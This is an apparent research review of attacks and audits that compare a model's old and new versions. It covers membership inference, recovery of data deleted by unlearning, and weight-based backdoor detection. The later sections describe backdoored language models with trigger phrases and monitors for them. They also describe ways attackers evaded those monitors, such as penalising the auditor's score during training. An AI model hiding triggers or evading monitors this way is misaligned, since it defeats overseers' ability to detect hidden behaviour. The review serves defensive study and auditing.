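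| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

With LoRA, the attack on GPT-2 did little better than guessing, but LoRA protected the larger models less. The comparison may also overstate LoRA's protection. Both methods used the same learning rate, and LoRA usually needs a higher one to learn as much, so some of the gap could come from the LoRA models having learned less from the data.

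Detection also depends on the data. On AG News, EZ-MIA detected 46.7% of the records used to fine-tune Llama-2 with LoRA and 39.4% of those used to fully fine-tune GPT-2, so a developer can't assume that LoRA alone will keep records private.

Ran, He and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *LoRA-Leak*, although some earlier studies had suggested that LoRA was safe. They ran fifteen attacks on models fine-tuned with LoRA for three passes and tested each on 512 members and 512 non-members. For Llama-2, the best attack had an AUROC of 0.765 on AG News, 0.721 on chatbot conversations and 0.775 on medical exam questions. The best attacks that didn't use the base model scored 0.735, 0.687 and 0.689. The base model was also a better reference overall than a model fine-tuned on similar news or on text generated by the target.

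EZ-MIA's AUROC for Llama-2 with LoRA on AG News was 0.961, compared with 0.765 in *LoRA-Leak*. The better attack explains only part of the gap, because the simple attack that subtracts average log-probabilities also scored higher in the EZ-MIA experiments (0.844) than in *LoRA-Leak* (0.705). The set-ups differed in several ways, including the LoRA rank, which was 16 in one and 4 in the other. An AUROC for LoRA is therefore hard to interpret without the training settings.

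The number of passes over the data also has a large effect. After ten passes, the best attacks on Llama-2 came close to an AUROC of 1.0, and on the chatbot conversations the attacks without the base model overtook those that used it. Ran and colleagues found two defences with fairly small drawbacks. One was dropout, which randomly switches off part of the LoRA update at each training step. At a rate of 95%, it reduced the best AUROC on AG News from 0.764 to 0.610 with almost no loss in prediction quality. Leaving two matrices in each layer's feed-forward block untrained reduced the best AUROCs by 0.12 to 0.15 but made the medical model somewhat worse. Differential privacy reduced the attacks' AUROC to about 0.5, but training took 7 to 31 times as long and the models predicted text less well.

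### What does the earlier version add?

Experiments on diffusion language models give a clearer measure of what the old version contributes. These models don't write from left to right. They fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides, so an attacker can choose which tokens to hide. Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*, use this as follows:

1. Find the 64 tokens in the record that the old version is likely to be least sure about.
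2. Mask all 64 and have both versions predict them.
3. Subtract the old version's log-probability for each true token from the new version's, cap the difference so that no single token dominates, and average.

They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA on 1,000 documents from each of six sources in turn, then tested how well attacks could tell those documents from 1,000 non-members. JUMP, which uses the old version, had a mean AUROC of 0.902. Their best attack without the old version, which compares the true token with the new version's other guesses, scored 0.609. With a second model, Dream, the scores were 0.942 and 0.638.

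These two attacks differ in more than whether they use the old version, but Jun and No also ran a closer control. They kept the 64 tokens selected with the old version's help and scored them using the new version alone. On LLaDA, the AUROC was 0.562, so selecting those tokens helped little without subtracting one version's scores from the other's.

The reference also had to be the right version. Computing the differences from LLaDA's instruction-tuned version instead of the true predecessor lowered the AUROC to 0.695. With a smaller distilled model, it was 0.605, no better than having no reference. For extracting text, by contrast, replacing Llama 2 with the unrelated Gemma had made almost no difference. EZ-MIA was less sensitive than JUMP, but replacing GPT-2-XL's true base with the smaller DistilGPT-2 still lowered its score by about 0.11.

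JUMP scored 0.526, close to guessing, after one pass over the fine-tuning data and 0.732 after two. But one pass is not always safe. EZ-MIA detected 54.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate after a single pass with GPT-2-XL, in an experiment with a far higher learning rate.

### Why is pretraining data harder to detect?

Fine-tuning may train a model three times on each of 10,000 records, whereas pretraining covers trillions of tokens, many of them only once. Each pretraining document has a small effect, and later training overwrites part of it. An outsider also rarely has a version of the model trained on everything except the document in question.

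For a time, published results suggested that membership inference worked on pretraining data anyway. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how flawed benchmarks produced this impression. The popular benchmark WikiMIA used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. The two groups differ in subject and wording, so a test can separate them without any information about the model. A classifier that only counted words, and never queried a model, detected 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, far more than the best real attack. Removing duplicates from the training and test sets separately can create a similar bias.

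Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from models whose developers had published the training order. They took a checkpoint from late in the first pass through the data and used documents seen before that point as members and later ones as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups come from the same source, and word-counting classifiers could not tell them apart. Six published attacks also failed, with AUROCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Five of them scored between 0.490 and 0.521 on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. The benchmark doesn't rule out stronger attacks, and the researchers cite later work that succeeded on pretraining data by training many reference models, at great expense.

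None of those six attacks used an earlier version of the model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested whether one would help. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B with extra documents inserted, choosing one from each matched pair by coin flip. The official model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions, served as an ideal reference that no real attacker would have.

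For 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, the average log-probability alone gave an AUROC of 0.519. Subtracting the average log-probability under the checkpoint from just before this stage raised the AUROC to 0.603. Using a model retrained on the official data in a different order as the reference gave 0.745, and the ideal reference gave 0.767. The earlier checkpoint was a weak reference because training on the 50 billion tokens had changed so much besides the model's predictions on these documents. Even with the ideal reference, a single threshold for all kinds of text detected only 3.8% of the documents used in the update at a 1% false positive rate.

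Training on similar texts can also make a record look as if it was used. The model with the insertions assigned scientific papers that neither model had trained on a log-probability that was on average 0.042 per token higher than the official model did. This was probably mainly because most of the inserted text was other scientific papers. Being in the training data added only another 0.023. An attacker who doesn't compare a suspected paper with similar papers that were certainly not used could easily mistake the effect of training on similar papers for evidence that the suspected paper was used.

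Repetition makes detection much easier. With the ideal reference, the share of scientific papers detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% for one copy to 41% for four and 79% for eight, although each of the higher counts had only about 100 pairs. After later training on instructions and preferences, 89% of the average effect of a single copy remained.

It is also easier to show that a developer used a collection than a single document, because small effects add up. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs with the ideal reference, and 87 with the real earlier checkpoint, for an 80% chance of detecting the training at the usual 5% significance level. A publisher with thousands of articles could supply that many, but would also need comparable articles that the developer had certainly not used.

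## Does deleting someone's data from a model expose it?

Deleting a record from a model can expose it to anyone who has the versions from before and after the deletion. The update removes the record's influence on the model, so the two versions differ mainly because of that record. With very simple models, an attacker can work out the deleted record almost exactly. With language models, researchers have recovered deleted sentences word for word, although many of those sentences could also be extracted from the old version alone.

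The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people the right to have companies erase their personal data. It is less clear how far this right covers models trained on the data. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, interpret such laws as also requiring companies to remove the data's influence from trained models. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) supposes only that people "may one day" be able to request this.

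Researchers call the removal of that influence machine unlearning. In exact unlearning, the developer trains a new version of the model without the data. Doing this for a large language model after every deletion request would cost too much, so many researchers work on approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the text being removed until the model predicts it badly. Other methods also train on some of the remaining data to limit damage to the rest of the model. Most methods need the data being removed as an input, so the developer has to keep it until the unlearning is done, often for months according to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026).

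### Recovering a value from two averages

Suppose a company publishes the average of ten people's values, which is 50. One person asks for deletion, and the company publishes the average of the other nine, which is 48. The ten values add up to 500 and the nine to 432, so an outsider can work out that the deleted value was the difference, 68. Before the request, they could not have worked out anyone's value. The company removed the person's data correctly, since 48 is exactly what it would have published if that person had never taken part.

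*Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) defines two goals for an attacker who sees a model before and after a record is deleted. In deletion inference, the attacker has two records and must tell which one the developer deleted. In deletion reconstruction, the attacker has no candidates and tries to work out some or all of the deleted record. Gao and colleagues succeeded at both, even though they assumed perfect retraining. They recovered deleted sentences in full from simple language models that predict each word from the previous one or two. When the dataset was small, they could also infer a deleted record's label, because the new version gives that label a slightly lower probability in general.

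### Linear regression and other simple models

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, extend the subtraction to linear regression, which predicts a number such as income by multiplying each of a person's features by a weight and adding up the results. Write $x$ for the deleted person's features, $y$ for their true income, and $\beta_{\text{before}}$ and $\beta_{\text{after}}$ for the two sets of weights. The matrix $C$ summarizes how the features vary together in the original training data. Then

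$$C\,(\beta_{\text{before}} - \beta_{\text{after}}) = (y - x^{\top}\beta_{\text{after}})\; x$$

The bracket on the right is a single number, the new version's error on the deleted person. Multiplying the weight difference by $C$ therefore gives a multiple of that person's features.

The average above is the special case in which everyone has one feature, always equal to 1. $C$ is then the number of people, 10, and the two weights are the averages, 50 and 48. The left side is 10 × (50 − 48) = 20, so the new version's error on the deleted value is 20, and that value is 48 + 20 = 68.

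With more features, the attacker can use the constant 1 to help find the scale. If the left side is (60, 20) and the second feature is always 1, dividing by 20 gives (3, 1), so the deleted person's other feature was 3.

The attacker can't compute $C$ without the training data, so Bertran and colleagues estimate it from public records drawn from the same population. Their attack also requires the weights from before and after the deletion, and they tested it by deleting one person's data at a time. The reconstructions were nearly perfect on income data from an American census survey in three states. A leading membership inference attack on the original model alone did little better than guessing, so almost all of the risk came from the deletion.

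The same approach works approximately for some other models. If a fixed network converts each input into a vector and only the last layer is trained, the attacker first recovers the vector and then searches for an input that produces it. For classifiers, Bertran and colleagues use a standard approximation of how the weights change when one record is deleted. Their reconstructions of deleted photographs closely resembled the originals, even though the model classified only about half of new photographs correctly. Their results on income classification were less accurate, and they did not test networks in which every layer is trained.

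### Extracting deleted text from a language model

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, attack language models after exact unlearning. Their attacker has the model from before and after unlearning, or access to the token scores of both versions, and knows the start of the deleted text, such as the first half of a sentence or a patient's name and date of birth. The attacker tries to recover the rest.

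Wu and colleagues treat the old version's predictions as a blend of the new version's predictions and $q$, the distribution of the deleted text. Solving for $q$ gives

$$\log q = \log p_{\text{after}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}})$$

up to a constant that is the same for every token. The guidance scale $w$ sets how far to extrapolate from the new version through the old one. It should be larger when training on the deleted text moved the predictions less.

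This is the Contrastive Decoding Diffing formula with the two versions swapped, so at $w = 2$ each token's score is its old probability squared, divided by its new probability. Suppose the true next token had a probability of 0.20 before the deletion and 0.05 after it, while a generic token had 0.30 in both versions. The true token scores 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8 and the generic one 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3, so the attack picks the true token, whereas the old version alone would have picked the generic one.

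Dividing by very small probabilities can produce nonsense. A token that fell from one in a million to one in ten trillion would score 10, higher than both of the others. A filter therefore removes every token whose probability in the old version is less than a hundred-thousandth of that version's top probability. In the example, the cutoff is three in a million, which excludes that token.

To test the attack, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each of three datasets, then fine-tuned the same base models again without 10% of the data. The table shows how often the attacker exactly recovered the missing part of a deleted text. MUSE contains BBC news articles, TOFU contains questions and answers about invented authors, and the WMDP subset contains biology papers.

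| Dataset | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Retraining protected the deleted text from people who had only the new version. Comparing the old and new versions more than doubled exact recovery in two cases. But for Llama2-7B on MUSE, most of the leak came from the old version, which would have revealed 38.4% of the texts even if nobody had asked for deletion. The gain from comparing versions shrank when the old version had trained on the data for more passes, since it could then reproduce more of the text by itself. Wu and colleagues chose the guidance scale by checking results against the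 true text, which a real attacker couldn't do, so the gains may be somewhat smaller in practice.

In a medical test, researchers fine-tuned a model on 1,000 invented patient records, then deleted 100 of them from the model. Exact recovery of the deleted records rose from 14% with only the old version of the model to 21% with both the old and updated versions.

### Is approximate unlearning safer?

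Approximate unlearning weakened this attack. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, the attack used both versions to recover 7.3–9.0% of the deleted answers across six approximate methods, compared with 12.0% after exact unlearning. The old version alone yielded 7.0%. Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to approximate unlearning damaging the new version, which makes its probabilities less useful to the attack.

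An attacker who also has the weights can do much better. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't require the start of the text. A language model has a table, the embedding matrix, with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. In many models, unlearning a text changes only the rows of the tokens that occur in it, so subtracting the old table from the new one reveals which tokens the deleted text contained. The attack then builds sentences from those tokens and keeps the ones that the old version predicts well and the new version predicts badly.

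When the researchers deleted eight news sentences at a time from Llama2-7B, the attack recovered 92–96% of them exactly, depending on the unlearning method. When they deleted 128 sentences together, it still recovered about 74%. The models had trained on each sentence five times, and the attack recovered fewer sentences when the models had trained on them fewer times.

A smaller experiment compared approximate unlearning with exact unlearning, which means retraining without the deleted data. The model appears to have had 1.1 billion parameters and trained for four passes over its data. The attack recovered 51% of the deleted sentences after approximate unlearning and 5% after retraining. Without the weights, it still recovered 27.5% after approximate unlearning. Wu and colleagues instead found that retraining exposed more than approximate unlearning, probably in part because their attack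 relies more heavily on the new version to choose plausible words. A developer who expects attackers to have both sets of weights should therefore prefer retraining, although some risk remains.

### Can a deletion expose someone else?

Deleting one person's data can also expose people whose data stays in the model, though they never agreed to any extra risk. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, illustrate this with the median. Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and a company publishes the median, 40. After the person earning 60 has their data deleted, four salaries remain. If the company takes the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 30, the salary of someone who did not ask for deletion.

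The median always reveals one person's value, even without deletions, so Cohen and colleagues construct a task that is safe until deletions begin. The dataset contains real records and some dummy records that the attacker controls. The program gives approximate answers to a few counting questions about the real records, and the number of dummies determines which questions it answers. A single set of answers can satisfy differential privacy. But an attacker who deletes the dummies one at a time gets answers to the whole list of questions, which is enough to reconstruct almost every real record.

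The attack works against any accurate program that behaves as if it were retrained after each deletion, and the number of dummies required can grow extremely slowly with the size of the dataset. The theorem shows that perfect retraining does not guarantee privacy in general, but because the task is artificial, it does not establish how much an ordinary model would leak.

Experiments on ordinary image classifiers provide some evidence that deleting training data can help expose the data that remains. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) let an attacker request the deletion of 5% of the training images. The attacker then tests whether other images were in the training data by comparing the two versions' confidence in each image's correct label. Confidence changes little for images still in the training data and more for images the model never saw. On balanced tests,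 where guessing scores 50%, the attack was 91–94% accurate on small colour photographs and 82% accurate on house numbers. Using only the new version's confidence, accuracy was 83–86% on the photographs and about 70% on the house numbers.

These classifiers were 100% accurate on their training images but much less accurate on new ones, which made them unusually easy to attack. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also found that undeleted records became easier to identify after unlearning, and that using both versions of the model improved the attack's accuracy by up to 12% over a simpler attack.

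### A definition that protects the people who remain

Cohen and colleagues propose a new requirement, which they call undeleted-safe. A simulator that receives only the model's first output and the values of the deleted records must be able to produce a sequence of later outputs that looks like the real one. If it can, the real later outputs reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what the simulator's inputs already reveal.

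An exact sum meets the requirement, because anyone who knows the first sum and the deleted values can subtract to get the new sum. A public bulletin board from which people can remove their own messages also meets it. Several stricter definitions rule out both. The exact median fails, because the simulator could not compute the next median, 30, from the first median and the deleted salary of 60.

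The definition deliberately leaves the deleted person unprotected. In the opening example, the deletion would still expose the value 68, and Cohen and colleagues argue that people may accept that risk to have their data removed. The definition also doesn't require the developer to delete anything. A company that published one median and ignored every deletion request would satisfy it, so the definition only makes sense alongside a separate requirement to honour those requests.

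*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of requirement. After a deletion, the outputs must follow the same distribution as if the record had never been included, and the whole sequence of outputs must satisfy differential privacy, which also gives the deleted person some protection. For sums and some forms of clustering, meeting both requirements reduces accuracy essentially no more than differential privacy alone, but for counting distinct values it can reduce accuracy much more. The paper gives no method for training a language model this way.

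### Does the attacker really have the old version?

Withdrawing the old version would make all of these attacks harder, but developers of open models can't do this because people who downloaded the old weights can keep them. A commercial provider can withdraw its dated versions, although an attacker may already have saved scores from them. The attacker would have needed to query the old version about the right person or text before it was withdrawn, which makes an attack on a stranger's data much harder.

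Inside a company, engineers and auditors may keep old versions of a model to undo a faulty update or investigate a problem. A person who requests deletion may also need access to the versions from before and after to check that their data was deleted. Xue and colleagues point out that the same access could be used against everyone else.

A developer of a closed model can reduce the risk considerably by withdrawing the old version when the new one appears and by hiding token probabilities. Processing deletion requests in batches also helps with simple statistics. If two people's data are removed from an average together, an outsider can work out only the sum of their values. Batching does less for text that a language model has memorized. Wu and colleagues found that the size of the deleted set made little difference, and in the *TRACE* experiments most sentences were still recoverable after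 128 simultaneous deletions.

Changing the new version afterwards is a weak defence. When Wu and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted, recovery fell only slightly. In the *TRACE* experiments, compressing the new version's weights to 4 bits left exact recovery at 95%. Adding enough random noise during retraining reduced what Wu and colleagues' attack recovered to roughly what the old version alone revealed, but the resulting model was barely better than one with no fine-tuning. Differential privacy stopped the attack on image classifiers but lowered their accuracy by 33–43 percentage points.

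I would therefore focus mostly on controlling who can use the old version. Destroying it would protect deleted data better, but auditors would have nothing to compare the new version with. A developer could instead keep the old version under strict access controls and let approved auditors run comparisons without copying it.

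## What do the changed weights show about the training?

An auditor who has the weights of both versions can often work out what a narrow fine-tune taught the model, such as a topic it brings up or a phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour. The effects of broad training are harder to identify this way, and attackers who know the auditor's method can often avoid detection. Most methods begin with the singular value decomposition, which splits the weight difference into separate directions and orders them by strength.

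### Splitting the change into directions

The decomposition writes the weight difference as a sum of outer products:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Here $v_i$ is a pattern in the layer's input, $u_i$ is the direction that the change adds to the layer's output when the pattern is present, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. For an input $h$, the change adds

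$$\Delta W h = \sum_i \sigma_i \, (v_i^{\top} h) \, u_i$$

Both $u_i$ and $v_i$ have length 1, and $v_i^{\top} h$ measures how much of the pattern $v_i$ the input $h$ contains. In the toy layer, one training step on the input $(1, 0, 2)$ produced a weight difference with a single term, where $\sigma = 0.25$, $v = (0.45, 0, 0.89)$ and $u = (-0.45, 0.89)$. The pattern $v$ is the training input scaled to length 1. For that input, $v^{\top} h = 2.24$, so the update moves the output by 0.25 × 2.24 = 0.56 along $u$, which is the same shift of $(-0.25, 0.5)$ as before.

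After a real training run, the sum has many terms. They don't correspond to individual training steps, because the decomposition requires the patterns to be at right angles to each other and training inputs rarely are. One direction can therefore blend several things the model learned. Reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the term unchanged, so the signs are arbitrary and an analyst has to check both ends of each direction.

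A direction's meaning depends on where its matrix sits in the model. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Petrowitsch and colleagues call the last matrix in each block a writer, because it adds the block's result to the residual stream. They call a matrix a reader if it takes the residual stream as input. In a writer, $u_i$ lies in the residual stream, so it can show what the fine-tune makes the model more likely to output. In a reader, $v_i$ lies in the residual stream, so it can show what the fine-tune trained the model to detect. An auditor would therefore look for a backdoor's behaviour in the writers and for its trigger in the readers.

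### Monitoring inputs with Watch the Weights

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the writers' directions to monitor a model while people are using it. They take the 20 strongest $u_i$ from each writer, or 40 per layer, and measure the cosine between each of them and the activation at every token. The monitor records the lowest and highest cosine for each direction on ordinary traffic as its calibration range. It flags any input whose cosine with a direction falls outside that direction's range, then widens the range to include it. If ordinary messages stay between −0.10 and 0.15 on some direction, a message that reaches 0.40 is flagged.

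False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more traffic. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the $n$th has a 1 in $n$ chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% after about 256,000 inputs.

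Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine groups of backdoored models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight groups, it flagged 93–100% of the triggered conversations, with a false positive rate below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%, and only 27% before the model had begun to answer, although their summary gives the 93–100% range for all nine groups. They think the lower rates occurred because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration traffic. With different trigger words, the same kind of backdoor was much easier to detect.

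The signal can be very clear when the trigger is rare. In one model that an attacker had poisoned through reinforcement learning, a single direction from layer 4 separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. It was the twelfth strongest direction in its matrix, so an auditor who looked at the first few would have missed it. At a false positive rate of 2%, the monitor flagged 99–100% of triggered prompts across five such models, while BEAT, a detector that uses only the model's outputs, flagged 0.3–32%.

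The old version matters because detection was perfect for some models but close to chance for others when Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights.

The same directions also reveal approximate unlearning. The monitor flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget him. It flagged 95% of conversations on forbidden topics in a model trained to answer harmful requests with nonsense, but only 36% in a model trained to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Removing the flagged directions from the third model's activations restored 77% of its original performance on the biology test and 39% on the cybersecurity test. The unlearning had evidently blocked access to much of the knowledge without deleting it, and the weight difference showed where the block was.

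### What did commercial fine-tuning focus on?

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method to explore three ordinary instruction-tuned models (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). They ran a million conversations through each model and collected the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring conversations for every direction. GPT-5.1 then summarized each set in at most ten words, and the researchers searched the summaries for keywords.

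Qwen had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama two. Qwen also used emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check this finding. About one in a thousand of the examples they sampled concerned Midjourney.

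The method missed larger parts of the same data. Politics made up 1.7–3.7% of the sampled examples, yet the method found no direction related to it. Mathematics made up 4.8–7.7%, but only 15 of about 1,000 directions related to it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the mathematics examples had barely changed the model, which solved only 8.5% of a set of school-level problems. They may be right, but an auditor still can't conclude from a missing direction that a developer left a subject out of the training data. The summaries are also rough. Between 47% and 67% of them contained the word "multilingual", which reveals little about any particular direction.

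More basically, the monitor and the summaries can only reveal behaviour that occurs in the traffic, so the backdoor stays hidden if nobody types the trigger.

### Turning a direction into words

An auditor can avoid the need for traffic by converting the directions into words. The simplest way is the logit lens, which takes a vector from the middle of the model and applies the output layer to it, as if the model had already finished processing. If $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits, the score for every token in the vocabulary is

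$$s(u) = W_U \, \text{norm}(u)$$

where norm is the rescaling that the model always applies before its output. Sorting the scores turns the direction into a ranked list of tokens. If a fine-tune taught the model to talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list for some strong direction.

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents a concept the same way as the last layer, which is often untrue. Suppose the output layer maps $(1, 0)$ to "whale" and $(0, 1)$ to "table". If a middle layer represents whales as $(0, 1)$ and the later layers swap the two coordinates, the logit lens will return "table".

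The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects for the later layers. It measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ alters the final layer, and averages the effect over many positions in ordinary text. The result is one matrix per layer, $J_\ell$, and the lens applies it before the output layer:

$$s(u) = W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell \, u)$$

In the example, $J_\ell$ swaps the coordinates and the lens returns "whale". The J stands for Jacobian, the mathematical name for such a matrix of effects. It takes a lot of work to compute, but an analyst can compute it once for each base model and reuse it for every fine-tune.

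A single average mixes positions where the model is doing different things, which adds noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens therefore sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters and computes a separate average for each cluster. It then combines the eight resulting matrices, weighting them so that the lens reveals unstated intermediate steps in test questions. For example, when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". Clusters that give incoherent readings get a small or negative weight. The J++-lens also calculates the effects differently, to stop noise from building up as it works back through the layers.

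Petrowitsch and colleagues applied all three lenses to weight differences. In their model that brings up whales after a trigger string, the highest-ranked whale word was 28th in the logit lens's combined list, 43rd in the J-lens's and first in the J++-lens's. The J-lens ranked whale words higher than the logit lens did within most individual layers, but it did worse in the combined list because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

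### Finding the trigger

An auditor who knows the behaviour may not know what triggers it. Petrowitsch and colleagues look for the trigger in the readers. They put each vocabulary token into a short message, run the suspect model on it, and measure how closely the activation in the early layers matches the strongest $v_i$. For three of their five kinds of backdoor, a trigger word ranked first or second, but the triggers also ranked high in the control models. For the other two, whose answers always repeat the same words, "hate" and "whale" ranked first, while the triggers ranked 811th and 112th. The method therefore finds what the fine-tune taught the model to detect, and the auditor still has to test whether a candidate triggers any unusual behaviour.

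*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) finds trigger words without running the suspect model. The models in this study answer questions about capital cities, and the user often suggests an answer. Normally the model gives the correct capital, but if the prompt begins with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user's wrong suggestion.

The method compares the suspect with a trusted reference, which here is a harmless fine-tune of the same base model:

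1. Run the base model on every token $k$ in the vocabulary, after neutral openings such as "The", and save the vector $x_k$ that reaches each reader in the early layers.
2. Subtract the reference's readers from the suspect's to get $\Delta W$, and give each token the raw score $a(k) = \lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert$, the size of the change in the reader's output for that token.
3. Compute the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes, and use their mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ to standardise the suspect's score:

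$$z(k) = \frac{a(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

4. Take each token's highest standardised score across the early layers, discard punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and return the token with the top score.

The raw scores are nearly useless because some tokens score high in every fine-tune of a given base model. Raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflected the base model. Standardising against clean fine-tunes removes what the base model contributes. Suppose a common token has a raw score of 9 in the suspect model, but clean fine-tunes average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standardised score is 0.4. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3 and clean fine-tunes average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its standardised score is 10. In a test on three backdoors, Khilar recovered a trigger word from all of them with standardised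 scores and from none with raw scores.

For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar had fixed the procedure before creating this trigger and seven others for the final tests. On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method returned a piece of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. An auditor can then try likely completions or delete the returned word from incoming prompts. In a test on six other backdoors, deleting the returned word reduced the share of successful attacks from 100% to 5% on average.

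Word frequency may have helped somewhat. To make the task harder, Khilar also trained the models to answer honestly after decoy phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". But "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three of the six phrases, while each word found only in decoys appeared in one. Frequency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in an earlier test with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", "protocol" ranked between first and fifth in three backdoored models and 107th in a counterpart trained to answer honestly.

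Khilar also tried to defeat the method. When the attacker left the first six layers untouched, the method still found 12 of 14 triggers. When the attacker left the first thirteen layers untouched and then filled them with random noise or with weights from a clean fine-tune, the method found none of 16. The most effective attacker added the auditor's score to the training objective as a penalty. This hid the trigger from the final answer in all eight models tested, and the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first at some individual point in each of those models, so a longer list of candidates might have caught it, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms a longer list would cause.

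The method detects a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. After Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the method still found its trigger. The evidence comes from one artificial task and models with at most half a billion parameters. The trigger appeared in one of every eight training examples, whereas a real attacker could hide a handful of poisoned examples in a much larger dataset.

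### Can a classifier recognize a poisoned adapter?

People share large numbers of LoRA adapters, small files that contain only the fine-tuning change, on sites such as Hugging Face. A site that has to screen thousands of them may need only a yes-or-no answer on whether each one has a backdoor. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to give that answer. The poisoned adapters in their study make the model output "HACKED" or similar text after a trigger.

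The classifier looks at the changes to four attention matrices in one late layer. For each matrix, it uses five numbers, including the overall size of the change and the largest singular value's share of the sum of the singular values. For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a share of 0.8, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoors to produce more concentrated changes, because linking one trigger to one response is simple to learn. For each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they trained the classifier on 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters, and it correctly classified all the test adapters, 50 of each kind.

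With only 50 harmless adapters per family in the test, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 6%. The harmless adapters were also trained on ordinary datasets, none of which paired the triggers with normal answers, so the classifier may be detecting unusual, repetitive training text rather than backdoors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade the classifier.

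Researchers can sometimes even identify the response from the weights. When 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, a response word like "HACK" ranked about fifth on average in the list of tokens for the strongest direction. At 1%, the word was usually missing from the top 20, although the classifier still detected the adapter.

Weight analysis works less well on larger models. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured how unevenly the change was spread across a model's matrices. This measure separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUROC was only 0.65 on the 7-billion-parameter version. The 0.65 figure is imprecise because that test included only four clean adapters. At the larger size, the random starting point of training affected the measurement more than the number of poisoned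 examples did. Khilar reports that TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, similarly found that weight analysis works best on small models and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

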